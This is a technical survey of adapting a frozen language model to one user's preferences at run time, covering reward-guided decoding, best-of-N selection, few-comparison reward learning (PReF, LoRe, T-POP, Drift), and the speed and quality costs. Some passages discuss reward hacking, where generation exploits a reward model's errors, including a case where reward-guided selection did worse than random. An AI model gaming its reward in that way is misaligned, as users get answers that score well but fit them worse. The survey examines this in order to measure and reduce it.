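# Test-time preference alignment: adapting a language model to a user without changing its weights, and what it costs in speed and quality

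## What it means to adapt a model to a user without changing its weights

Test-time preference alignment fits a language model's answers to one person's preferences while the model is running, without changing its weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn input text into a prediction. A developer could retrain the weights for each user, or train a small add-on called an adapter, but would then have to store and serve a different model or adapter for each person. Test-time methods use one shared copy, called the frozen model, and change its input, its computation as it runs, or its output.

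A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, the system runs the network over the text so far. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which often contains 100,000 or more. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes in sequence, which account for most of the user's wait.

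### Four places to intervene

Suppose a user who likes short answers with a worked calculation asks, "What is a fixed-rate mortgage?" The frozen model tends to produce five paragraphs with headings.

The simplest method is to edit the prompt. The system can add an instruction stating the user's preferences ("Answer in three sentences and include a worked sum"), or include as in-context examples a few earlier questions with the answers this user chose.

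A developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and adjust how the system chooses each token. For the first word, the frozen model might give a 60% probability to "There", which opens a survey of mortgage types, and 40% to "You", which opens a direct explanation. If a reward model (a model that scores how well an answer fits a preference) scores the direct opening higher for this user, the system can add that score to the frozen model's own, pick "You", and repeat the process for the next token.

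The system can also work with complete answers. In best-of-N, it generates several answers, such as eight, and returns the one the user will probably like most. Alternatively, it can give the model a single draft with a written criticism, such as "too long, and no numbers", and have it write a second version.

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the step-by-step production of tokens. Methods that act during decoding can change either the final token probabilities or the internal states, which are the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer inside the network. This gives four points of intervention: the prompt, the internal states, the choice of each token, and the finished answer. Anyone who can send text to a model can edit prompts and select or revise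 answers, but methods that act during decoding often need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models do not provide.

Many methods that keep the language model frozen still need a trained reward model, and some train another add-on. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), for example, leaves a 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trains a ranking network of 1 to 30 million parameters that uses the model's internal states to score its answers. The label "training-free" in the title of Pan and colleagues' survey is therefore a little misleading, because the survey includes methods that steer a frozen model with a reward model that must be trained first.

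### Turning choices into a score

The usual raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the person preferred. To get from pairs to scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in the form now standard for language models. If r(x,y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, then

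P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))].

The probability that a person picks one answer over the other depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

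An ordinary reward model pools the choices of many people. To personalize it, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, add the user u as a third input alongside the prompt x and response y, and write the reward as r(x,y,u). They note that one person's interactions are often too few to learn much from. A person's preferences also depend on context, so someone who wants three sentences on mortgages may want three pages on a medical diagnosis.

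### The shared objective

Given a reward, why not simply return the answer with the highest reward? Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the user's taste, and somewhere among all possible texts there will be nonsense that it happens to score highly. So most methods that use a reward aim, openly or not, at a compromise. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the frozen model produces answer y. Among all probability distributions p over answers, find the one that maximises

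average reward under p − β · KL(p ‖ π).

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from p, of log(p(y|x)/π(y|x)). It is zero when p equals π and grows as p moves away from π. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the answers in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the distribution from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

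This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising during decoding, has a compact derivation. Take the objective, add a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative for each answer to zero. This gives r − β(log(p/π) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for p yields π · exp(r/β) times a factor that is the same for every answer, and that factor is 1/Z. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

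Suppose the mortgage question has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Frozen model | Reward | Frozen probability × exp(reward) | New probability, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five paragraphs, no sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| B: three sentences, no sum | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| C: three sentences and a sum | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

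With β = 1, the products in the fourth column add up to 2.15, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. Answer C has the highest reward but not the highest new probability, because the frozen model gave it only 0.1. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 with a KL penalty of 0.30, for a net value of about 0.77. Always returning C would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(10), or 2.30, for a net value of −0.30, which is worse than the 0.5 from leaving the frozen model unchanged. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets C dominate, while a larger one keeps the new probabilities close to the frozen model's.

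The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that the frozen model would produce once in a million tries needs a reward about 14β higher to become as likely as a near-certain one. Reweighting therefore works well only if the model already produces what the user wants at a reasonable rate. Some evidence suggests that it often does. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that putting a human-written preference description in the prompt substantially improved the fit of a frozen model's answers. Prompting partly avoids this limit because it changes π itself instead of reweighting it. It also needs no explicit reward, so it fits the formula only loosely.

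### Training towards the target, or approximating it

One way to get answers that follow π* is to change the weights until the model's own distribution comes close to it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects preference pairs, fits a reward model to them, then adjusts the language model by trial and error to raise reward minus β times the KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this is the same as shrinking the divergence between the trained model and π*. In this Bayesian view, the frozen model is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief.

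Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. They rearrange the solution to read r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the developer can fit the new weights θ directly to preference pairs by minimising

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π(y_l|x)] ),

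where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the other one, and σ the logistic function.

Both routes build one reward into the weights, so a service with a million users who each have their own reward would have to train a separate model for each one. The alternative is to leave π unchanged and imitate π* while generating. Nobody can match π* exactly for real text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and a 100,000-token vocabulary allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

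There is, however, an exact way to break the target into single steps, and *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from it. At each step, the probability of each possible next token is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the frozen model could continue the answer from there. The logarithm of that average is the soft value function. In the mortgage example with β = 1, suppose answer A begins with "There" and answers B and C begin with "You". For "There" the average is exp(0) = 1. After "You", the frozen model goes on to B three times in four and to C once in four, so the average is 0.75 × 2.72 + 0.25 × 7.39 = 3.89. The weights are then 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 and 0.4 × 3.89 = 1.55, which normalise to 0.28 and 0.72, exactly the share of A and the combined share of B and C in the table. A real model has far too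 many continuations to list, so a method has to estimate the average from a half-written answer, and much of the error in token-by-token guidance comes from that estimate.

### Measuring the cost

Latency is the time one user waits for an answer. Throughput is the number of answers the whole system completes per second. A method can reduce throughput while barely changing latency. For example, generating eight answers side by side on a half-idle graphics processor may take hardly longer than generating one, but the processor still does eight answers' worth of work, which slows responses for other users at busy hours. Madhow and colleagues criticize best-of-N on these grounds, because it multiplies the computation for every query by N.

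Counting forward passes per token gives a figure that does not depend on the hardware. Ordinary generation needs one pass per token, while a method that compares the model's predictions with and without the preference text needs two. However, the count does not account for the size of the network. A pass through Ma and colleagues' small ranking network takes almost no computation time, whereas scoring a pool of answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took them about as much as generating the pool.

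Clock time captures all of this, but only for one machine and one implementation. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the token scores of two models to make answers safer. On one named graphics card, an 8-billion-parameter model took 3.3 seconds per answer by itself and 16.9 seconds with the mixing, about five times as long. A faster setting took about twice as long as the model by itself and kept roughly 80% of the safety. The task there is not personalisation, but it would be useful to have the slowdown and the benefit at two settings for every method.

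Memory also limits how many users a system can serve at once. A separate reward model has to share the processor's memory with the language model. Generation caches intermediate results for every token so far, so long prompts and parallel answers take up more memory.

Finally, set-up for each user can take time before the first personalized answer. An adapter that takes S seconds to train and saves d seconds per answer compared with some test-time method makes up its training time after S/d answers. Chen and colleagues timed set-up and generation separately on an 8-billion-parameter model. In-context examples had no measured set-up time, and generation took 2.09 seconds with one example and 2.23 seconds with eight. Training a low-rank adapter on the user's examples took about 0.37 seconds, after which answers took 0.66 to 0.76 seconds.

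That threefold gap in generation time looks too large to come from the adapter, which adds a little computation and saves only what the model would have spent processing examples in the prompt. The adapted model probably wrote shorter answers. Seconds per answer depend on both a method's speed and the length of its output, and also reporting seconds per token lets readers separate the two. Chen and colleagues' set-up times also leave out the shared training that several of the compared methods need before any user arrives.

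### Measuring the quality

The reward model's own score is the easiest number to report, but it is least informative when the same reward model guided the generation. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, call such evaluation circular. A higher score shows that the search succeeded, but the search would succeed just as well if the scores were wrong. Raising the score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes is called reward hacking. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personal reward models are more vulnerable to it than general ones because they learn from a small and possibly narrow set of one person's choices.

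Many papers instead report accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred answer first. This at least uses real choices, but a model that ranks two finished answers well can still be a poor guide for generating a new one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) discusses this discrepancy as the "proxy gap". Rezk and colleagues therefore add policy accuracy, which measures how often the combined score that steers decoding (the frozen model's log-probability plus a weighted reward) is higher for the answer the user preferred. Reward-model accuracy predicted policy accuracy only weakly. Like reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy is measured on existing answers, so it cannot show what the system would generate.

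A judge model, a language model that grades or compares answers, can assess new text. For personal preferences, the developer usually gives it a description of the user, and Xie and colleagues point out that the result is a simulation of that user's satisfaction. A judge that agrees with people in general can still be poor at predicting one person's preferences. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who marked one of two answers as better or stayed neutral. Judge models with no information about the annotator matched that person's verdict 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, where random guessing would give 33%. Adding eight of the person's own past judgments, with spoken explanations, brought the best judge to 58% and 56% respectively. On average across set-ups, the personalised judges did not reliably beat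 always guessing the annotator's most common verdict. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

The remaining option is to compare the output with something the user wrote. ROUGE does this by counting shared words and phrases. Rezk and colleagues built such a test from researchers' abstracts and titles. The system is given an abstract, proposes a title, and is scored on its overlap with the real one. Ma and colleagues argue that word overlap is better than measures of meaning because a person's style is in the exact wording, which measures of meaning lose. They also train their ranking network on ROUGE, so they check the results with BLEU, another overlap score. This guards against overfitting to ROUGE, but BLEU has the same weaknesses as other overlap scores. A title the researcher would have been happy to use still counts as a failure if its words differ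 from the original's. Overlap scores also require a text by the user. Such texts exist for titles and reviews, but not for the mortgage question, where the user wants to read an explanation and has never written one.

These measures can disagree. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, giving a frozen 7-billion-parameter model eight in-context examples instead of one raised its score for fit with the user's preferences from 4.1 to 6.5, but its ROUGE score only went from 0.298 to 0.310, a change within the margin of error.

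## Learning a new user's preferences from a few comparisons

A reward model trained only on one person's choices needs far more data than most people would supply. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that such a model took more than 500 comparisons from a single user to reach full accuracy. Their method, PReF, needs 10 to 20 because it learns most of the reward model from other people's choices beforehand.

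PReF writes the reward of user u as a weighted sum:

r_u(x,y) = w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x,y).

Each φ is a base reward, a score computed the same way for every user. In the mortgage example, φ₁ might measure brevity and φ₂ the presence of a worked calculation. Only the weights w differ between users, and a negative weight means the user dislikes what that base reward measures.

The base rewards can be learned from earlier users' choices, so nobody has to name them in advance. These choices form a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers, and a 1 wherever the user preferred the first answer. If people's tastes differ along only a few dimensions, a short list of weights per user and an equally short list of scores per pair can reproduce most of the table. Shenfeld and colleagues get a first version of both lists from a singular value decomposition, a standard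 way to factor a matrix. They then train a network to output the base rewards, adjusting it and the users' weights together to fit the recorded choices. They asked GPT-4 to label the main dimensions, and it produced names such as "Informal vs. Formal".

The training data must contain many people's judgments of the same pairs of responses. Existing datasets rarely do, so Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users. For one dataset, they used GPT-4o to simulate 84 users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "formal". For another, they had it role-play the roughly 1,500 participants in PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models, using profiles the participants had written.

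### Estimating the weights

For a new user the base rewards stay fixed. For the t-th comparison, let d_t be the base rewards of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user makes that choice with probability σ(w·d_t), where w·d_t is the weighted sum of the differences. The estimate is the w that maximises

L(w) = Σ log σ(w·d_t) − (c/2)|w|².

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a user who always chose the shorter answer would get an infinite weight on brevity. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so at the maximum

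c·w = Σ (1 − σ(w·d_t)) d_t.

Each answer shifts the weights towards what the user chose, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, so surprising answers count for more than expected ones. L is concave, so it has a single maximum, and finding it is an ordinary logistic regression with a handful of unknowns.

### Choosing the next question

The curvature of L at its maximum shows how firmly the answers so far pin down the weights:

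H = Σ p_t(1 − p_t) d_t d_tᵀ + cI, with p_t = σ(w·d_t).

For a candidate pair with difference d, the uncertainty about the reward difference is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d). PReF shows the user the pair with the largest uncertainty. Ideally, d points in the direction where H is smallest, so Shenfeld and colleagues steer one answer towards that direction and the other away from it.

Take two base rewards, brevity and calculation, with c = 1, and let every pair differ by the same total amount, 2.

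| Question | Difference, chosen minus rejected (brevity, calculation) | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same content, one answer shorter. The user takes the shorter. | (2, 0) | (0.52, 0) |
| 2. Same length, one answer with a sum. The user takes the sum. | (0, 2) | (0.52, 0.52) |
| 3. A longer answer with a sum against a shorter one without. The user takes the longer. | (−1.4, 1.4) | (0.27, 0.80) |

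After the first answer, H is 1.77 for brevity and still 1 for calculation. A second brevity question would have an uncertainty of 2/√1.77 = 1.50, and a calculation question 2/√1 = 2.00, so the system asks about calculation. After the second answer, the two weights are equally uncertain, and so is every direction that combines them. The system could then just as well ask the user to choose between brevity and calculation.

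The final weight on calculation is larger than the weight on brevity. If one new answer is a point better on brevity and another is a point better on calculation, the model predicts a 63% chance that the user will choose the second. The standard errors, from the diagonal of H⁻¹, are still about 0.66 and 0.72, as large as the weights.

The fourth question would compare a shorter answer with a sum to a longer one without, because H is now smallest in a direction that combines both tastes. This is an odd choice, since the model already gives an 84% chance that the user prefers the first answer. The criterion targets uncertainty about the size of the reward difference, so the user's choice will sometimes be easy to guess. Even so, in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones.

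### What PReF achieved

With the 84 simulated users, a judge model preferred PReF's answers to unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Another method, VPL, which uses a network to infer a user's type from the comparisons, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. PReF did better than VPL only from about ten comparisons.

On the simulated PRISM users, PReF won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. Putting the participant's own written instructions in the prompt won only 61.9% of the time. Much of PReF's lead over prompting probably reflects what simulated users like in general, because its base rewards were trained on about 110,000 choices by simulated users. A single reward model shared by all users also came within about 10% of PReF on the same data.

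Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with real people, which is rare in this literature. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT (an appendix shows results for 25). Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 comparisons set the weights, and in the last 15 the volunteer chose between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

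The result is encouraging, especially because the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the 15 answers. GPT-4o produced many revisions of its standard answer in different styles, and the system picked the one with the highest reward for that volunteer. A revision picked for the average volunteer might also have beaten the standard answer, but the study didn't test this.

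Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use nearly the same model, except that each user's weights must be positive and add up to one. A user who dislikes what one base reward measures then needs another that points the opposite way. They tested how often the fitted reward ranks a new user's preferred answer first:

| Data | Comparisons per new user | One reward for all | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
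| Simulated users, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, real participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users are a favourable case for LoRe because Bose and colleagues created them as weighted mixtures of ten reward models, which is exactly what LoRe assumes. The two results with real people are hard to reconcile. Fifty comparisons raised accuracy by about 2 points on Reddit (6 when the base rewards had less training data), while four comparisons raised it by 10 on PRISM. All three rows report ranking accuracy, so they don't show whether better ranking leads to better answers, which is the "proxy gap" that *Personalized RewardBench* describes.

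### Learning while answering: T-POP

PReF collects comparisons from the user before it starts answering their questions. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead collects comparisons on the questions the user asks anyway, and uses no data from earlier users. It treats the task as a duelling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and must balance using the best option so far against trying others. In the duelling version, it picks two options at a time and learns only which one won.

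For each question, T-POP generates two answers. It builds the first by choosing the tokens that the frozen model and the current personal reward model together score highest. It builds the second the same way, but adds a bonus for tokens about which the reward model is uncertain. The bonus has the same form as PReF's √(dᵀH⁻¹d), with the gradients of a small neural network in place of the base rewards. The user picks an answer, and the system retrains the network in the background on all choices so far.

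The bonus raised T-POP's score on ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model not used for guidance. After 20 rounds, T-POP scored 0.64 with the bonus, compared with 0.51 when the second answer was instead drawn at random from the frozen model and 0.57 when noise was instead added to the choice of tokens.

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP with GPT-4o as the user, giving it one of four preferences: creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. In one test of "concise" on an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary answers scored 0.39 and answers to a prompt asking for concision scored 0.44. T-POP reached 0.56 after five rounds, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. Amulet, a decoding method that uses a written preference instead of feedback, scored 0.67. Across all models and preferences, T-POP's ArmoRM scores were on average 14.7% higher than Amulet's. But when three judge models compared each method's answers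 with ordinary ones, T-POP won 95.5% of the time and Amulet 95.4%.

A test with corrupted feedback raises a bigger doubt about how much of the gain comes from learning the user's taste. Qu and colleagues reversed a share of the simulated user's choices at random. With 30% reversed, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as evidence of robustness. With half reversed, the choices carry essentially no information about the user, yet the score was still 0.610, against 0.451 for an untrained reward network. More than three quarters of the gain from training therefore remained without usable feedback, so something other than the user's taste must account for much of it. Even with 90% reversed, when the network should learn the opposite preference, it scored 0.493, still above the untrained network.

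T-POP is also slow, taking 23.26 seconds per query, or 0.18 seconds per token, which is about twice as long as Amulet. Scoring the candidate tokens adds to this time, but the retraining does not. The experiment also simulated only preferences that a real user could state in a word, whereas comparisons should be most useful for tastes that people can't easily describe.

*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) uses the duelling approach to choose the best persona from a fixed set, which the system writes beforehand from the user's history. With only a few options to rank, it should need fewer answers from the user, but it can't learn a preference that none of the personas includes.

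### Predefined attributes: Drift

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also expresses a user's reward as a weighted sum, but its base rewards are a handwritten list of 41 attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To score an answer on "emotional", for example, a small language model computes the answer's log-probability twice, once with the prompt "You are an AI assistant" and once with "You are an emotional AI assistant". The score is the difference between the two, so no attribute needs training data.

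Drift estimates the weights by adding up the differences d_t over all the user's comparisons and scaling the total to length one. This gives the direction of logistic regression's first step from zero, when every choice is equally surprising. In the mortgage example, the differences add up to (0.59, 3.41), which gives weights of 0.17 and 0.99. These are more lopsided than the 0.27 and 0.80 from the full estimate, because Drift doesn't discount choices that earlier ones had made predictable. However, updating the total with a new comparison takes only an addition. Kim and colleagues report that logistic regression was unstable with little data, but their version labelled each answer separately as a win or a loss, whereas PReF's works on differences within a pair.

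During generation, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights and uses them to shift the frozen model's token scores. Each token needs one pass of the large model and eight of the small one, which can run in parallel.

Kim and colleagues tested generation on simulated personas with 100 comparisons each. They judged the answers with a separate reward model trained on thousands of the persona's choices, which is a good safeguard against reward hacking. Drift beat the unmodified model's answers 61% to 62% of the time. Best-of-10 with a reward model trained on the same 100 comparisons won 52% to 53% of the time, and fine-tuning with DPO did about as well. These alternatives are weak baselines because they had to learn the persona's preferences from 100 examples, with no data from other users. Kim and colleagues say in the preprint's abstract that Drift "significantly" outperforms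 RLHF, but in the published version they call the performance comparable.

There is little evidence from real people. Kim and colleagues tested Drift on only six PRISM participants, each with more than 50 comparisons. For one of them, Drift predicted about 70% of held-out choices after 50 examples. The evidence on generation is limited to individual cases, which the participants themselves did not rate.

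### Doing without questions

The factorized ranking model that Ma and colleagues published in September 2026 has no weights to fit for a new user. A small network scores each answer using the frozen language model's internal states for the question, the user's profile and the answer. The profile is a summary or a few items from the user's history. Ma and colleagues trained the network on 64 generated answers per prompt, each labelled with its ROUGE score. Scoring 64 new answers took about 0.1 milliseconds when the system had saved the internal states during generation, and 0.13 seconds when it had to recompute them. Reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters took 2.4 seconds on average.

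On product and business reviews, this ranker scored higher on ROUGE than PReF, by 0.004 to 0.016, and LoRe, by 0.011 to 0.014. The weights were fitted using up to eight past interactions per user, and all the methods chose from the same 64 answers. The gaps are small relative to the scores, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.27, and the comparisons used for fitting came from word overlap, not from users' own choices. A method that reads the user's labelled examples directly did slightly better than the ranker.

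Ma and colleagues then gave each user the weights fitted to someone else. The scores changed by at most 0.0008 for any trained method, including their own, so the personal part of the reward had almost no effect. They attribute this to the user's profile already being in the prompt, which personalised all 64 answers before selection. If that holds more widely, fitting weights is worthwhile mainly for users with no history to put in the prompt.

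### The cost to the user

Reading two 100-word answers takes most of a minute, so PReF's 15 comparisons take a new user roughly ten minutes. The two answers in each pair are deliberately very different, and the prompts aren't ones the user asked. Someone who wants a single mortgage explanation would get it faster by typing "three sentences, with a sum". For someone who uses an assistant every day, ten minutes could be worthwhile if their preferences last.

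T-POP spreads the user's effort over ordinary use, but it adds a second answer to read each time, generated partly to test what the user prefers. The early answers are also weaker. In the "concise" test, the score after five rounds had risen about 60% of the way from an ordinary answer's score to its final level. In other tests, scores peaked only after 40 to 60 rounds.

PReF and LoRe avoid much of this by assuming that a new user's preferences are a mixture of earlier users' preferences. Xie and colleagues note that recommender systems also use data from similar users when feedback is sparse. The assumption is surely partly right, since many people want shorter or less formal answers. But if the base rewards don't capture a preference, no number of questions will reveal it, because the system can't construct a pair of answers that differ in that respect. Shenfeld and colleagues suspect that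 some of their volunteers were indifferent because the base rewards covered only a few traits, perhaps none that these people cared about.

Adding base rewards lets the model represent more tastes, but each one adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base rewards. They used simulated PRISM users, all played by one language model from short written profiles, and real people probably differ from each other in more ways than these simulated users do.

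## Generating several answers and keeping the one the user should prefer

A personal reward model can score answers but not write them. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers from the frozen model.

In the mortgage example, the frozen model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The user's reward is lowest for A (five paragraphs) and highest for C (three sentences with a sum). Best-of-N returns A only if all N answers are A, which has probability 0.6^N. It returns C if at least one answer is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N.

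| Answers generated | A | B | C | KL divergence | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.08 | 2.43 |

Only the order of the rewards matters here. If C's reward were 200 instead of 2, the table would be the same, but the exact solution π* would change a lot.

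The last column is the usual formula for the KL divergence. The derivation replaces each answer's reward with its percentile u among the frozen model's answers. If no two answers tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the result is log N − (N−1)/N.

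Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound, because a model can produce the same answer twice. In the mortgage example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30, but the formula gives a higher value at N = 30. For long texts, which almost never repeat, the formula is close to exact.

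The divergence from the original model grows slowly with the number of answers, reaching at most 5.9 for a thousand, but the chance that the selected answer outscores a fresh one rises quickly. Beirami and colleagues show that this chance is at most N/(N+1) for N answers, which is 83% for five and 97% for thirty. But this win rate uses the reward model's own scores, so it doesn't measure how often the user would prefer the selected answer.

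### A test on people's own writing

*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) tested best-of-N on five tasks from two public benchmarks, LaMP and LongLaMP. The system has to write a news headline, a paper title, an abstract, a product review or a Reddit post in the style of a particular user. The headline and title tasks used the 30 users with the longest histories, and the other tasks used the 20 with the longest. These users had written an average of about 360 to 1,100 texts each, depending on the task, so they are far from typical.

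The frozen model was Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), with a few similar texts from the user's history in its prompt. It generated up to 30 answers per prompt, with the randomness turned up to make them differ, but removing duplicates left only about 25 headlines or 17 titles per prompt.

The "true" score of an answer was its ROUGE overlap with what the user had actually written. Picking the answer with the highest true score gives the best result any selection could achieve, which Zhang and He call the oracle. A reward model isn't given the user's text, so it has to predict the overlap. Zhang and He compared one reward model trained on everyone's data with separate ones for each user. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and an adapter. The personal approach therefore still trains an adapter of about 4.6 million parameters for every user, but attaches it to the reward model, where training takes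 about a third as long per example as on the language model.

### How much the extra answers can add

Suppose the true scores of answers to one prompt have mean μ, and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of exp(t(X−μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t, where X is the score of one answer. Let M be the highest of N scores. Then for any positive t,

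exp(t·E[M−μ]) ≤ E[exp(t(M−μ))] ≤ N·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ μ + (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, so

E[M] ≤ μ + σ√(2 ln N).

Zhang and He call this growth logarithmic, but the square root makes it slower than that. The formula is also an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee any gain. For normally distributed scores, the exact expected maximum is 1.16σ above the mean with five answers and 2.04σ with thirty, while the bound gives 1.79σ and 2.61σ. Going from one answer to five therefore raises the expected maximum more than going from five to thirty.

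Selecting answers with a learned reward model achieves only a fraction of the gain from selecting by their true scores. If the true scores are linearly related to the model's predictions, that fraction is ρ, the correlation between them, because an answer with a predicted score k standard deviations above average has an expected true score only ρk standard deviations above average.

Zhang and He extend this to a whole population of users. They say a reward model has collapsed for a user if its correlation is below 0.1, which usually means it gives nearly the same score to everything. The collapse rate α is the share of such users. For the remaining users, the hacking rate β is the share of prompts on which the correlation is negative, so that the model ranks the answers backwards. With ρ₊ and ρ₋ as the average correlations on correctly and backwards-ranked prompts, the effective correlation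 is

ρ_eff = (1−α)·[(1−β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|],

and the expected score after selection is approximately μ + ρ_eff·σ·c√(ln N), where c is a constant fitted to the oracle's results.

Averaged over the five tasks, ρ_eff was 0.20 for the pooled reward model and 0.61 for the best personal one. With the exact maxima for normal scores, the expected gains are:

| Reward model | 5 answers | 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
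| Perfect (ρ = 1) | 1.16σ | 2.04σ |
| Best personal (0.61) | 0.71σ | 1.25σ |
| Pooled (0.20) | 0.23σ | 0.41σ |

Choosing from five answers with the better reward model gives better results than choosing from thirty with the pooled one. The pooled model would need about 3,000 answers to match those results, so a better reward model helps far more than generating extra answers.

Zhang and He report that the law matches the measured scores to within about 3% on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured the correlations on the same validation data as the scores, so the match doesn't show that the law can predict scores on new data. The 3% is also relative to the whole score, most of which could be reached with a single answer, so the error is a larger share of the gain from generating several. The law also assumes that ρ is the same for good and bad answers, though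 Zhang and He note that the best answers are usually the hardest to tell apart.

### Why ordinary reward models failed

On paper titles, the pooled reward model ranked the candidates backwards on 46% of prompts, and its picks were no better than random ones. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but random scores would also rank the candidates backwards on about half the prompts, so the 46% mostly indicates that the model could barely tell better titles from worse ones. The headline results show hacking more clearly. When the prompt contained a written description of the user instead of examples, a random headline scored 0.112 and the pooled model's choice out of 30 scored only 0.099.

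Personal reward models trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, collapsed for 25% of users on product reviews, while the pooled model collapsed for none. As a result, the personal models chose worse reviews overall, even though their average correlation was higher (0.43 against 0.40).

Collapse was more common for users whose candidate answers all had similar ROUGE scores. On headlines, it affected 33% of users in the half with less varied scores and 7% in the other half. If nearly every training example has a score around 0.1, always predicting 0.1 gives a small squared error. Reddit posts didn't fit this pattern, since collapse affected 25% of users in each half.

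### Learning which examples to trust

Zhang and He's fix is to have the reward model predict a variance s² along with the expected score m. For a training answer with true score y, the loss is

½ log s² + (y−m)²/(2s²).

A large s² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the logarithm adds a penalty that grows with s², so a large variance lowers the loss only where the model predicts poorly. The gradient with respect to m is (m−y)/s², so noisy examples have less influence on the predicted score. Zhang and He added another loss that pushes apart the predictions for high-scoring answers, since best-of-N has to choose among those.

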